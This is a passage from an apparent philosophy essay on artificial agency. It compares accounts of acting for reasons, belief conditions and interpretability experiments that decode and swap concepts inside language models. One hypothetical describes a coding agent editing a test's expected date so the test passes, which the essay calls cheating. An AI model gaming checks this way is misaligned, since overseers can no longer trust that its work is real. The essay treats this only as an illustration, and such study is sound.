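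The case of the mimic is the hardest of these to accept, because two programs could make the same moves for the same immediate causes, yet only one would be acting. Butlin accepts this, and he also denies that Swampman, the accidental duplicate with no past, would be an agent as soon as he appeared. He considers basing agency on reasoning at the moment of choice, but neither AlexNet nor DQN does much reasoning then. He concludes that the difference between them must lie in their training.

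This is a good argument about DQN, but it is less persuasive about systems that reason before they choose. The route-finder compares routes and picks another when a road closes, whereas DQN just picks the move with the highest estimated value. If agents are things that choose means to ends, it seems odd to count DQN as an agent and exclude the route-finder. A visitor who follows a friend's map through an unfamiliar town is acting, although she never learned the streets herself. Butlin could reply that she has learned many other things, including how to read maps. That would justify requiring an agent to have learned something, but not to have learned the value of these particular means.

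### When the cheese loses its value

DQN uses model-free control, in which a system chooses actions by their stored values. In model-based control, the system predicts what each action would lead to and evaluates those outcomes. In *Model-based reinforcement learning as cognitive search*, Daw describes model-based control as a search, like exploring routes on a mental map. He contrasts it with a prominent theory of the brain chemical dopamine, according to which animals learn whole sequences of actions without any search.

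Suppose two programs each control a simulated rat in a maze with one junction. A left turn leads to cheese, worth 10, and a right turn leads to water, worth 6. Both programs have learned the maze thoroughly. Then the cheese spoils and becomes worthless.

The model-free program has stored only a value of 10 for turning left and a value of 6 for turning right. A run ends when the rat reaches the food or water, so there is no later reward to add, and the program updates its value by a simple rule:

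new Q(left) = old Q(left) + 0.2 × (reward − old Q(left))

Its next four runs go as follows.

1. Since 10 is more than 6, it turns left and gets nothing. The value of left falls to 10 + 0.2 × (0 − 10) = 8.
2. Since 8 is more than 6, it turns left again. The value falls to 8 + 0.2 × (0 − 8) = 6.4.
3. Since 6.4 is still more than 6, it turns left a third time. The value falls to 6.4 + 0.2 × (0 − 6.4) = 5.12.
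4. Since 5.12 is less than 6, it turns right.

The model-based program stores what each turn leads to separately from what each outcome is worth. It works out the value of an action only when it has to choose:

value(a) = sum over all outcomes o of P(o | a) × U(o)

P(o | a) is the probability that action a leads to outcome o, and U(o) is the current value of that outcome. Each turn in this maze leads to one outcome with certainty, so turning left is worth 1 × 0 = 0 and turning right is worth 1 × 6 = 6. The program turns right as soon as it has the new value for cheese.

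The number of wasted visits, three in this case, depends on the learning rate. With a rate of 1, the model-free program would still need one visit before it changed its choice. Suppose instead that each rat tastes the spoiled cheese in its cage. The model-based program can lower the value of cheese while the rat is still in the cage, and turn right on the next run. The model-free program's value for turning left is still 10, because it has not turned left since. *Information generation as a functional basis of consciousness* makes the general point that a system with an internal model can adapt to new goals without trial and error.

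Psychologists use the same idea to study animals. In experiments that Adams and Dickinson published in 1981, rats learned to press a lever for food, and the experimenters then paired either that food or a different one with illness. The rats later pressed less if the food they had worked for was the one paired with illness. The lever delivered no food during this test, so the rats could not have learned from new presses that the food was now bad. They seem to have connected pressing with the food, and the food with its new value.

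A quick change of behaviour does not always show that a system has a model. A model-free program might have trained on thousands of mazes in which a red light came on whenever the cheese was bad. It could then have stored a low value for turning left when the light is red, so it would turn right as soon as the light came on, without predicting anything. The test is informative only if the system has not already learned what to do in that combination of circumstances.

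A maze with one junction is also a bandit problem, because the choice does not affect any later choice. A program that had learned only this maze would therefore not be an agent on Butlin's account, whichever method it used. In a maze with several junctions, it could learn to make one turn so that it could make another later.

### Facts that count in favour of an action

In the later paper *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) argues that systems that search ahead with a model are capable of something we can reasonably call acting for reasons. He argues that they represent facts that count in favour of their actions, given their goals, and act on the basis of those facts.

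As long as the rat's goal is to get cheese, the fact that left leads to cheese counts in favour of turning left. This fact explains why the model-free program gives left a high value, but the program does not represent the fact. The value it stores for left, 10, would be the same if left led to bread of equal worth. The model-based program represents what turning left leads to and uses this in choosing.

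This resembles Davidson's primary reason, with the value the program gives to cheese serving as the pro attitude and its prediction that left leads to cheese serving as the belief. The program combines the two through a simple form of practical reasoning. If researchers changed either one, its calculation would lead to a correspondingly different choice. Davidson's climber, by contrast, loosened his hold because his belief and want unnerved him, and he compared no options. The program's choice is a clear example of a reason causing an action in the right way, though it does not show what that requires in general.

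A model-free program may still have something like a desire. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* attributes to Arpaly and Schroeder the reward theory of desire, on which intrinsic desires are states of a reward-based learning system. Suppose Louis is dancing with Ella. When she moves her left foot forward, he moves his right foot back, and she smiles. His representation of her smile makes a learning signal more likely, and the signal strengthens the connection between seeing her step and making his own. A representation of cheese could play the same role for the model-free rat, so the rat might want cheese. However, it has no belief-like state that connects turning left with getting cheese. The desire helped form the rat's habit, but it cannot now guide the rat by combining with a prediction about where the cheese is.

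### Dung's five dimensions

Dung (2025), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, thinks that no single condition can capture all the ways in which agents differ. He describes them along five dimensions:

- **Goal-directedness.** At the low end, attributing goals to a system helps us to predict it, because it keeps seeking or maintaining certain states. This is true of every living thing and of a chess program, but not of a pocket calculator. At the high end, the system has goal-directed control, which is Dung's term for choosing as the model-based rat does.
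- **Autonomy.** A system has some autonomy if it can start behaving without anyone deliberately setting it off. It has more if it relies on what it has learned instead of on what its designers built in.
- **Efficacy.** This is the ability to affect the world without someone else's help. A program that acts only inside a video game has little of it. A person with locked-in syndrome also scores low, although she may score high on everything else.
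- **Planning.** A system scores higher the further ahead it can plan. The minimum is a learned sensitivity to instrumental value, which Butlin makes a condition of agency itself.
- **Intentionality.** Dung uses this word for the ability to act for reasons, not for the general property of being about something.

Dung gives each system a profile across these dimensions and does not assume that one system must always rank above another. He calls one system more of an agent than another overall only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. This improves on Longin's scale, which had no place for two intermediate kinds of agency when neither ranked above the other. Dung treats only goal-directedness as necessary for agency. A robot that chose its movements at random might set itself in motion and knock things over, but it would have no purpose, so Dung would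 not call it an agent.

Dung argues that, on this scheme, what Butlin calls acting for reasons belongs at the top of the first dimension and does not yet reach the fifth. Philosophers have usually thought that an agent's reasons must be states of the agent as a whole. When someone reaches for a cup, her brain may calculate the outcomes of several possible arm movements and select one. She has a reason to pick up the cup, but she is unaware of these calculations and has no reason of her own for bending her elbow at that particular angle. If selecting actions by their predicted outcomes were enough for acting for reasons, the calculations in her motor system would count as reasons too.

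The example shows that a calculation inside an agent is not always the agent's own reasoning. But the motor system is only a part of the person, who also has beliefs and desires about the cup. The model-based rat has no level of thought above its calculation, and the whole program chooses by means of the search. Butlin can therefore deny that the two cases are alike. To support the objection, Dung has to say what else a system needs for a reason to be its own. He proposes beliefs and the ability to reflect on them.

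### What counts as having a belief

Dung takes his conditions for belief from Newen and Starzak (2022), in *How to ascribe beliefs to animals*. There are three.

1. The system has informational states that are sufficiently separate from its motivational states. They can combine, to varying degrees, with one another and with different motivations.
2. These states have at least a minimal structure, typically with elements that represent objects, properties or substances.
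3. The system is sensitive to new information, can group together information about the same object or kind of situation, and can adjust its informational states in the light of new evidence.

Ruhr University Bochum's *What it means when animals have beliefs* (2020) describes birds that hide worms and peanuts. If they get hungry within a few hours, they look first for the worms, which they prefer. After enough time for the worms to spoil, they go to the peanuts. If a rival watched them hide the food, they later move it. The birds thus use information about where the food is both to eat it and to protect it, as the first condition requires.

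A program can search ahead with a model and still fail some of these conditions. R-Max, Butlin's example of a model-based method, keeps one table of which state follows each action and another of the reward to expect in each state. It looks a fixed number of steps ahead and chooses the action that begins the most rewarding sequence. Because the tables are separate, R-Max does reasonably well on the first condition. But suppose there is cheese in two corners of a maze. The reward table has a row for each corner but none for cheese. If the program finds that the cheese in one corner has spoiled, it lowers the value of that corner only and still expects a reward in the other. It has no element that represents cheese, and it does not group together what it learns about cheese. Tasting bad cheese in its cage would not lower the value of either corner.

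This example supports Dung's objection better than the comparison with motor control does, because it shows that searching ahead is not enough for having beliefs. It doesn't show that model-based systems in general lack them. The program in the one-junction example stored a value for cheese, not for a place, and a larger program with that kind of structure might meet all three conditions. Dung thinks some present or near-future model-based systems could conceivably meet them.

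The first condition also assumes that we can separate what a system takes to be true from what it wants. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) questions whether these must be distinct components. It describes a framework in which an agent's ways of representing and evaluating the world arise together from its goal. A rat that cares only about cheese might divide the maze into places nearer the cheese and places further away, without representing the corridors. The rat could still have beliefs about the maze if it could use the same information for another purpose. But if the cheese spoiled and the rat's map was useless for finding water, it would be hard to say that the map had contained beliefs about the maze.

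### Owning a reason

Dung thinks that causing a system's behaviour is not enough to make a belief the system's own reason. In people, he thinks, whether a reason is their own often depends on whether they can consciously call it to mind, or can reflect on it and endorse it. He bases his requirement for systems on the second ability because it does not obviously require consciousness. A system must be able to represent its reasons as reasons, consider them, and approve or reject them as a result.

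Suppose a coding agent predicts that changing the expected date in a test would make the test pass. Since its goal is a passing test, this prediction counts in favour of the change. An agent with the ability Dung describes could also consider whether the prediction is a good reason to make the change, and reject it because the test exists to catch wrong dates. A system that only searched ahead would avoid the change if it already valued a correct function enough. Otherwise, it would calculate that cheating was the better option, and it could not question its goal.

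Dung proposes that having beliefs and being able to reflect on one's reasons in this way are together sufficient for acting for reasons. He leaves open whether they are necessary, since a system might own its reasons in some other way. So a rat that passes a devaluation test but cannot reflect on its reasons might still act for them. This also weakens his objection to Butlin, because if reflection is only one way to own a reason, a model-based system that cannot reflect may still own its reasons.

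Dung gives two reasons for leaving consciousness out of his account. First, consciousness is hard to investigate, so if agency depended on it, we would be equally unsure what agency is and which systems have it. Second, a separate concept of agency can explain differences between animals and machines that theories of consciousness do not. Dung openly defends his account as useful, and these reasons support that defense, but they do not show that an unconscious system could own its reasons. If owning a reason did require experience, our uncertainty about which machines act for reasons would be justified. Dung accepts that this is an open question, and that unconscious beings that score highly on all five dimensions may be impossible.

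Requiring reflection for acting for reasons may bring back the demanding account of agency in another form. To represent a reason as a reason, a system seems to need the concept of a reason, or something close to it. Davidson similarly held that a believer needs the concept of belief, which led him to deny thought to infants and dogs. Newen and Starzak reject his argument because they think it makes human belief too intellectual and so sets the standard for animals too high. The same objection would apply to anyone who requires reflection, even if they accept Newen and Starzak's conditions for belief.

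The consequences would be less severe for Dung than they were for Davidson. An infant who could not act for reasons would still be an agent to some degree, because she has goals and can start moving by herself. Dung's table of examples lists humans and "perhaps intelligent animals" as having intentionality, and all living beings as having some goal-directedness. So reflection would be a high level of one kind of agency rather than a requirement for being an agent.

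Even people seldom reflect before they act. A driver who brakes for a child could endorse her reason if asked, but no such endorsement caused her to brake. Dung requires only the ability to reflect, so her braking can count as acting for a reason of her own. But then whether the reason is her own depends on what else she can do, even though the same states might cause an animal to stop in the same way. If every reason needed an actual endorsement, each endorsement would seem to need a reason too, and so on without end.

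There may be an intermediate kind of action. *Two kinds of purposive action* distinguishes actions done for reasons from unreflective actions based on information, which occur because they are in fact reasonable. The model-based rat turns right because water is now the better outcome, which fits the second description. If so, part of the dispute between Butlin and Dung is about which kind of action should be described as done "for reasons". A real difference in ability remains, because a system that can reflect may give up a goal that the other kind of system can only pursue more or less well.

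### Modelling what would have happened

Butlin and Dung both allow that systems can have some agency without predicting outcomes. In *Agency as a functional kind*, Davoody Beni (2026) makes prediction essential. He proposes that something is an agent because it can make counterfactual models of the outcomes of its actions. A model is counterfactual if it covers actions the system does not take, as when the model-based rat represents the water it would have reached by turning right. Davoody Beni calls this ability "super-explanatory", and he intends the definition to include natural and artificial agents.

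Davoody Beni's proposal classifies the earlier examples differently from Butlin's. DQN estimates how good each possible move would be but does not represent what the move would lead to, so on a strict reading of "models of outcomes" it is not an agent, although Butlin counts it as one. A route-finder with a supplied map represents where other turns would lead. If planning and then following a route counts as its action, it may be an agent on Davoody Beni's proposal, though Butlin excludes it because it has not learned.

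Davoody Beni's criterion fits the idea that agents choose between alternatives, and it explains why the model-based rat can respond at once when an outcome loses its value. But the ability to model outcomes may not explain everything else we associate with agents. A chess program may model the result of every move open to it and still do nothing until someone starts a game. On Dung's account, it would score well on planning and poorly on autonomy, and a better model of chess would not make it more autonomous. A definition based on modelling alone also leaves out whether the system cares which outcome occurs, since a program could predict the results of turning left and right and then choose at random.

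In the working paper *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025, updated July 2026), Chai and Railton also describe a functional kind, but base it on seven connected capacities. An agent represents its surroundings and the behaviours available to it, has goals, and uses these to give its options expected values. It then chooses an option, plans and monitors what it does, and learns when the results differ from its expectations. The seventh capacity is autonomy, or doing all this more or less without outside control.

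Each capacity comes in degrees, and simple agents may lack some of them. A sponge larva can't plan and has only a precursor of a nervous system, but it swims towards light, dodges threats and finds a place on a reef to settle. A grain of sand might follow the same path, but the current would be carrying it. A robot vacuum may learn a map of a room and turn itself on to check for dust. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that the larva and the vacuum are agents, as long as we keep their limits in mind.

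They agree with Butlin about image classifiers, but their reason is that these systems only predict and categorise and so take no actions. This argument is nearly circular, since someone who thinks AlexNet acts will say that labelling a picture is its action. Butlin's explanation is better because it points to something AlexNet's training lacks.

Chai and Railton list self-reflection, memory for past events and theory of mind among the further abilities of more sophisticated agents. Self-reflection seems to fit better there than among the requirements for basic agency. Their placement of theory of mind differs from Longin's, who uses a simple form of it as a test for the middle level. Chai and Railton leave open whether artificial agents would need consciousness or emotion to solve problems as generally as people do. Their account of basic agency does not depend on the answer, because the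 question concerns how capable an agent can become.

A system could have all these capacities and still not act as a single agent. Suppose one part of the rat's program values cheese and another values water, and control passes between them every few steps. Each part might predict outcomes perfectly while the rat went back and forth at the junction. Shea's (2026) *Representation and Agency* argues that systems also become more like agents as they get better at keeping their representations consistent and their behaviour unified in purpose, and that accounts of AI agency have largely overlooked this. This is a practical problem for a coding agent, which may record in its notes that it has repaired the leap-year function and then choose its next edit as if the function were still broken.

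## Evidence of beliefs, goals and plans inside language models

When a coding agent's notes conflict with its edits, someone who reads the notes and someone who watches the edits will attribute different beliefs to it. To apply a middle-ground account of agency to the agent, we need to know which internal states it has and what they do. This question concerns the form of those states, specifically whether any of them functions as a belief, a goal or a plan. It can have an answer even if the states' content is derived and the agent is not conscious.

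### Three grades of evidence

Evidence for a belief-like or desire-like state can take three forms, listed here from weakest to strongest:

- **Behavioural evidence.** The system does what something with that belief or goal would do.
- **Decoding evidence.** Researchers can work out from the system's activations what the belief, goal or plan would be about.
- **Intervention evidence.** Researchers change an internal state, and the system's behaviour changes in the way that the state's supposed content predicts.

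Interventions are simple when a designer has written the states into the program. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, describe a simulated agent in a T-shaped maze. It can go left, go right or look at a cue, and it may find cheese or get a shock. Its belief-like states are probabilities for things it cannot observe directly, and its desire-like states are preferences among the things it might observe. The researchers can change either and work out what the agent should do next. Nobody designed a language model's internal states to be beliefs or preferences, so researchers have to find candidates before they can change them.

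### Behaviour that fits a goal

An agent may fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt et al., 2025) tried to separate the two. It tested models on tasks that required gathering information, thinking hard and carrying out a plan, and estimated their capabilities from smaller subtasks. It defined goal-directedness as the extent to which a model used those capabilities for the larger task. By this measure, most models were not fully goal-directed. Goal-directedness scores were consistent across tasks and differed from task performance.

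This is better evidence about goals than a success rate, since success depends on ability as well as effort. The consistency also suggests that the measure reflects a lasting property of each model. But a model that can do every subtask may still be bad at combining them, which would look like a lack of commitment to the goal.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, collected all three grades of evidence about GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model from OpenAI. They gave it a text map of a grid and told it to reach a goal square one step at a time. They ran it ten times on each of 300 grids, which ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from open floors to mazes. The model chose worse moves as the grids got larger and the walls denser. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and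 the goal, did not significantly change its performance, so the model was not just following a habit such as moving right.

Its response to keys is harder to interpret. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. Arghal and colleagues then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. They suggest that it had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. Its behaviour is consistent with a weak desire for keys, a false belief that it might need one, or only a habit.

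### Reading a map from activations

Arghal and colleagues therefore recorded the model's activations just before it began to reason, and trained probes to predict from them what was in each square of the grid. The best probe was right about 70 per cent of the time, and up to 76 per cent on the 11-by-11 grids. A simpler, linear probe was right only 39 per cent of the time on those grids. The reconstructed maps were imprecise. On average, they placed the agent and the goal less than two squares from their true positions, but they missed many of the walls.

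They then compared the model's moves with these decoded maps and found that, on average, 82.5 per cent were the best available on the map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, about 58 per cent would have been right on the decoded one. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the model's failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than the lack of a goal.

That is a reasonable way to explain a mistake, and we explain people's mistakes the same way. But on average across the five grid sizes, about 87 per cent of the moves were best on the real grid. If the decoded map were what the model believed, it should predict the moves better than the real grid does. Arghal and colleagues answer that they had reduced a blurred map to a single best guess for each position. When they allowed several candidate positions for the agent and the goal, the decoded maps fitted the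 moves better than the real grid did. But each extra candidate also gives a move another chance to count as right.

They also tried to decode the model's next ten moves. After the model had reasoned, they could predict its first move 66 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent before it reasoned and 25 per cent by guessing. For the first five moves together, the best result was 7.3 per cent. Random guessing would give

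0.25⁵ ≈ 0.001, or 0.1 per cent

so the activations contain some information about later moves. But this is an easy baseline to beat, because real routes are not random. On an open grid, a decoder that guessed the same direction five times in a row would probably do better than 0.1 per cent.

### Why decoding is not enough

A probe can show that information is decodable from a model's activations without showing that the model uses it. GPT-OSS-20B had just read a description of the whole grid, so we should expect traces of that description to remain in its activations whether or not they affected its moves.

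Earlier probing studies left the same question open to different degrees. List cites Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), who found individual neurons in language models that tracked the locations of places and the dates of events. They cautiously called these the basic ingredients of a world model. The network that learned Othello in the same year provided stronger evidence, because changing its representation of the board also changed the moves it predicted.

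Arghal and colleagues made a preliminary attempt at such an intervention by replacing some of the model's activations with those from a grid in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Replacing activations in one layer at the positions where the probes had worked had no effect. The model's choices changed only when they replaced the activations in every layer at once, either at the description of the grid or just before the model answered. Replacing every layer's activations for the description is close to giving the model a different description, so it does not show that the map they had decoded was guiding the model.

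### Swapping a spider for an ant

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, reported interventions on several of Anthropic's Claude models that had more specific effects. They began by finding directions in the activations that correspond to words. For each layer they calculated

J = average of (change in the final layer ÷ small change in this layer)

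The average covers a thousand passages and includes effects on later words in each passage. Applying J to an activation therefore estimates which words the activation generally disposes the model to say, now or later. Gurnee and colleagues call this method the Jacobian lens. The words it produces often appear in neither the prompt nor the answer.

Gurnee and colleagues asked a language model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The direction for "spider" was strong in the model's middle layers, though the model never wrote the word. When they swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" directions in the activation and left the rest unchanged, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

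This is the change we would expect from the content, because an ant has six legs. An intervention that merely disrupted the model could have produced any number, or nonsense. The swapped-in concept also seems to have led to the answer by a step of reasoning, unlike the states that unnerved Davidson's climber. On List's account of control, a state makes the difference to an action if the agent would not have acted that way without it, and would have done so with it in other similar circumstances. A swap tests both conditions by removing one state and supplying another.

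Gurnee and colleagues repeated the experiment on 50 prompts that required an unstated intermediate step. The swap produced the predicted answer 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the animals took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model first identified the animal and then used it to find the number. If the direction for "ant" already included some of the direction for "6", and the animal swap simply inserted the answer, both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

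Sonnet 4.5 also seemed to plan ahead when it wrote verse. Given a first line that ended in "night", it completed the couplet with "Prepared to face the coming fight." Its internal state for "fight" was already strong at the start of the second line. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped that state for "light", the line ended in "morning light" instead. The model had changed "coming" to "morning" before it reached the rhyme, so the state for the rhyme was affecting the words that led up to it. This is a plan in a modest sense, because a future word can guide present choices. It doesn't show that the model would keep to the plan if a more attractive option came up halfway through the line, as Bratman's account of intention requires.

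The same study contains a clear example of information that researchers can decode during a task even though the model does not use it for that task. Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish and had to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, or continue the passage. The word "Spanish" was strongly represented inside the model in all three tasks. When researchers swapped it for "French", the model changed its answer about the language and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Something else in the model was tracking the language for that task. Researchers who had only decoded the word might have concluded that it controlled the model's output in all three tasks.

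Even an accurate probe may draw mostly on the part of an activation that has less effect on the model's answer. For 90 prompts, Gurnee and colleagues built probes for the intermediate concept without using the lens, then split each probe into a part that matched the lens directions and a remainder. The remainder accounted for more than 85 per cent of the probe's variance, but swapping it changed the answer in only 28 per cent of cases, and in 6 per cent when they also held the lens directions fixed. Swapping the smaller part that matched the lens changed the answer in 61 per cent of cases.

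These are the strongest results so far for belief-like states in language models, but they have limits. The swaps failed in 30 per cent of cases even in the larger models. In other tests, Gurnee and colleagues swapped one country, month, animal or number for another in sixteen kinds of question, and got the predicted answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Failures were most common when the original concept had been weak. Some of the words the lens produced made no sense to the researchers. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an explainer about the method, reproduces a small example on an open model, but this falls far short of an independent check of the main results.

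### From concepts to attitudes

Chalmers has proposed that researchers interpret AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes. The aim, which he calls thought logging, is a running record of what a system believes, wants and intends. It would contain entries like "believes that the test fails" and "has the goal that the test passes", not just a list of active concepts. Arghal and colleagues present their maps and plans as a contribution to this project.

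The lens does not yet produce entries of this kind. If "spider", "legs" and "eight" are all strong, a researcher can guess how they are related, but the list does not include the connection. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this and think the model may organise its concepts in ways their method misses.

Identifying the attitude is even harder. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying out a sentence about a painting, and the concept "orange" became strong as it copied. The model had only brought the idea to mind. It was not representing the painting as an orange, and nothing suggests that it wanted an orange. A concept was also more likely to appear when the model was told to ignore it than when it was not mentioned. A strong concept may therefore be part of a belief, a goal, a passing thought or a failed attempt to keep something out of mind.

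These attitudes differ in what the state does next, which one of the experiments tested. The prompt listed a series of choices between A and B that ended in A, described the latest outcome as having made the model happy or sad, and instructed it to consider whether to repeat its choice or switch. Words for repeating were strongly represented in the model when it was "happy", and words for switching when it was "sad", although the prompt mentioned both strategies. Exchanging them reversed the model's choice in both cases. The state worked like a decision, because it represented an option and brought it about. It is weak evidence of a desire, though, since the prompt supplied the feelings and the model had nothing to gain from either letter.

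### Theories that admit language agents

How much this evidence matters depends on what beliefs and desires are. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider a range of theories, starting with those that require the least internal structure. According to dispositionalists such as Robert Stalnaker, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. They hold that to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if it were true. A coding agent that keeps editing a function until the test passes seems to have some of these dispositions. Interpretationists such as Davidson and Dennett also attribute beliefs and desires based on how a system behaves.

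On these theories, behavioural evidence is enough if it is plentiful and covers many situations. Interventions can help predict what the agent would do in unobserved situations, but they do not reveal a further fact that makes it a believer. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that even a simple reinforcement learner could have beliefs on Stalnaker's theory. That makes the theory a poor guide for anyone who wants a middle-ground account, because dissatisfaction with purely behavioural tests led to the search for internal states.

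Representationalists hold that beliefs and desires depend on what is inside the believer, so the evidence that counts for them comes from decoding a model's internal states and intervening on them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote Schwitzgebel's estimate that most philosophers of mind probably accept some version of representationalism. They conclude that language agents can have beliefs and desires according to almost all the theories they discuss.

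One exception is the hedonic theory of desire, on which wanting something to be true means being disposed to feel pleasure when it seems true. If machines cannot be conscious, they have no desires of this kind. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that we can conceive of an agent who acts purely from duty and takes no pleasure in it. A hedonic theorist could say that such an agent has a motive but no desire. The reply is still enough for a middle-ground account, which needs a state that motivates action as a desire does, whatever we call it.

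Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's main examples are the Smallville agents, for which a desire is a sentence in the memory file that begins "You desire that". The surrounding program gives these sentences their roles by feeding them to the language model when the model generates a plan. The agents also consider their goals when deciding whether to pay attention to something new, and some philosophers think that directing attention is part of what desires do. This is a good case, but it depends on the file's contents influencing the model's plans. A model could receive a sentence stating a desire for a Valentine's Day party and still generate a plan for a quiet day at home.

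List uses simpler definitions, on which beliefs are representations of what things are like and desires are representations of a target state or rankings of possible states. He thinks we have good reasons to view many AI systems as having both. Some critics say such systems are only mechanisms, but List points out that a person is also a biophysical system, and that describing her neurons does not make it false that she voted for a reason. He is right that the two descriptions are compatible, though this leaves open whether a particular AI system has beliefs or desires. He quotes Levinstein and Herrmann's view that whether AI systems have beliefs is "largely an empirical matter".

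### Inconsistent answers

The best-known empirical objection is that language models contradict themselves. As List describes it, a model may give different answers to different users, or to the same question in different words, so its answers do not seem to reflect any stable state. Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, thinks we should be more willing to call a system an agent if it adapts robustly to achieve coherent goals in many environments. He notes that language models may instead respond to irrelevant features of the prompt. If a model's answer to a question changes with such features, the model does not seem to have a belief about it.

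List, following Levinstein and Herrmann, replies that accurate beliefs could help a model predict text. People need an accurate picture of the world to find their way from Prague to Toronto, and a model continuing a traveller's story might benefit from one too. This explains why training might produce beliefs, but it does not explain the contradictions. A model could also predict text by imitating many people who disagree with one another.

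A better reply distinguishes a state from the answers it helps to produce. After an intervention on a single state, Sonnet 4.5 labelled a passage as French while continuing it in Spanish. One system can therefore track the same fact in two ways, and its answer to a question may depend on only one of them. If something similar happens without an intervention, inconsistent answers would show that the model's information is poorly integrated, but not that it has none. Poor integration would still count against full beliefs, which should be available for many purposes, but less against the simpler, belief-like states that a middle-ground account requires.

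How long a state has to last also depends on the task. Two runs of the same coding agent may trace the same fault to different parts of a program. Each run could still have a belief, as two programmers who disagreed would, even if the model has no single opinion about the program. But for the repair to be an action, the run that carries it out must keep to its diagnosis over perhaps fifty steps, or have some reason for revising it. Inconsistency within one run is therefore a much more serious objection than inconsistency between runs.

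### Whose belief is it?

If two runs can have different beliefs, those beliefs cannot simply belong to the network, because both runs use the same weights. The same weights may also be serving thousands of other users in unrelated conversations. An understanding of leap years could belong to the network, since it is available in every conversation, but the goal of making this particular test pass has to belong to something that exists only while the agent is working on it.

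One candidate for what holds the beliefs and goals is a character that the model plays. Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds argued in 2023 that we should think of a language model in conversation as playing a role. One of their examples is twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to guess it. A model can be the first player, answer every question and finally reveal the object. But if the user regenerates the last reply, the model may name a different object that fits all the same answers. It seems that the model never chose an object and was only saying the sort of thing that a player who had chosen one would say.

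Gurnee and colleagues' experiments show that a model can represent its answer internally, at least briefly, before giving it. They asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered, its internal representation of "soccer" was strong, and swapping that for "rugby" changed the answer to rugby. This does not show that the model had already settled on soccer when it was told to think of a sport, so Shanahan and his colleagues could accept the result.

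The role-play view also raises a problem for decoding beliefs. Suppose a model is writing a story about a programmer who thinks her code is correct, but the reader can see a bug in it. The model has to track both the bug and the programmer's opinion. A researcher who finds a representation of the code as correct still has to determine whose belief it is. According to Gurnee and colleagues, earlier work found that the same internal directions encode an emotion whether it belongs to the user, a fictional character or the Assistant, the character that a chatbot normally plays.

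But the Assistant may be more than one character among many. Gurnee and colleagues compared a finished Claude model with the version that had only learned to predict text. They gave both a message in which a user reported taking 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and no longer being in pain. As the models processed the part about pain, the finished one had strong activations for "unsafe" and "dangerous", and the earlier one for "pain" and "feels". When the finished model played someone other than Claude, "fictional" and "disclaimer" often became strong as its turn began. The earlier version did not show this pattern, nor did the finished model when it spoke as Claude. Further training seems to have given the network a default point of view, so that it represents other roles as departures from that default.

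This does not refute the role-play view, because an actor who has played one part for years may also slip back into it. In any case, someone playing a part can still perform real actions, as when an actor playing a cook really fries an egg on stage. If the Assistant is a character who repairs software, the file on the programmer's disk still changes, and we can still ask whether a state that represents the test as failing helped to change it. The role-play view bears more on whether that state belongs to a lasting subject than on whether it had any effect.

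The other candidate is the whole agent, including its notes and tools. List attributes free will to the whole AI system and not to the computer that runs it, just as we attribute it to a person and not to her brain. An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues gives some support to treating beliefs the same way. They suppressed the strongest lens directions throughout a band of layers in Sonnet 4.5, which severely damaged its ability to reason in several steps without writing anything down. The model did much better on mathematics problems when it could write out its working. They suggest that it was using the written text to store what it would otherwise have had to hold internally.

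If part of a train of thought can be in written text, it is arbitrary to attribute only the part in the activations to the agent. A coding agent may read a file at step 3, note that it mishandles leap years, and rely on that note at step 40. The model's activations at step 40 represent the fault only because of the note. The belief that guides the repair therefore seems to belong to the model and its notes together, while the knowledge of leap years needed to understand the note belongs to the model.

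### The failing test

A coding agent's repeated attempts to make a test pass are good behavioural evidence that it can have that goal. There is also decoding evidence, since Silva and colleagues could often tell from a model's activations whether the current code passed its tests. Gurnee and colleagues found that when Sonnet 4.5 was asked to read code containing a bug, it represented the bug before saying anything about it.

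An experimenter could easily alter the agent's notes by pausing it after it has recorded that the leap-year test fails, changing "fails" to "passes", and letting it continue. If the agent then reported that the job was done, the note would have been working as a belief. If it ran the test again, the note might have had no influence, or the agent might just check its notes. The experimenter could find out which by taking away the agent's ability to run tests.

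The activations are harder to change in the right way. The lens can be used to swap "fails" for "passes", but no single word expresses the thought that the function ignores leap years. Most of Gurnee and colleagues' swaps used a short prompt with one or two hidden steps. In a longer repair, the agent would see the failing test again at the next run, and its activations might return to what they were before. That would not count against the original state, because a person who briefly believed that a test had passed would also change her mind when she saw the result.

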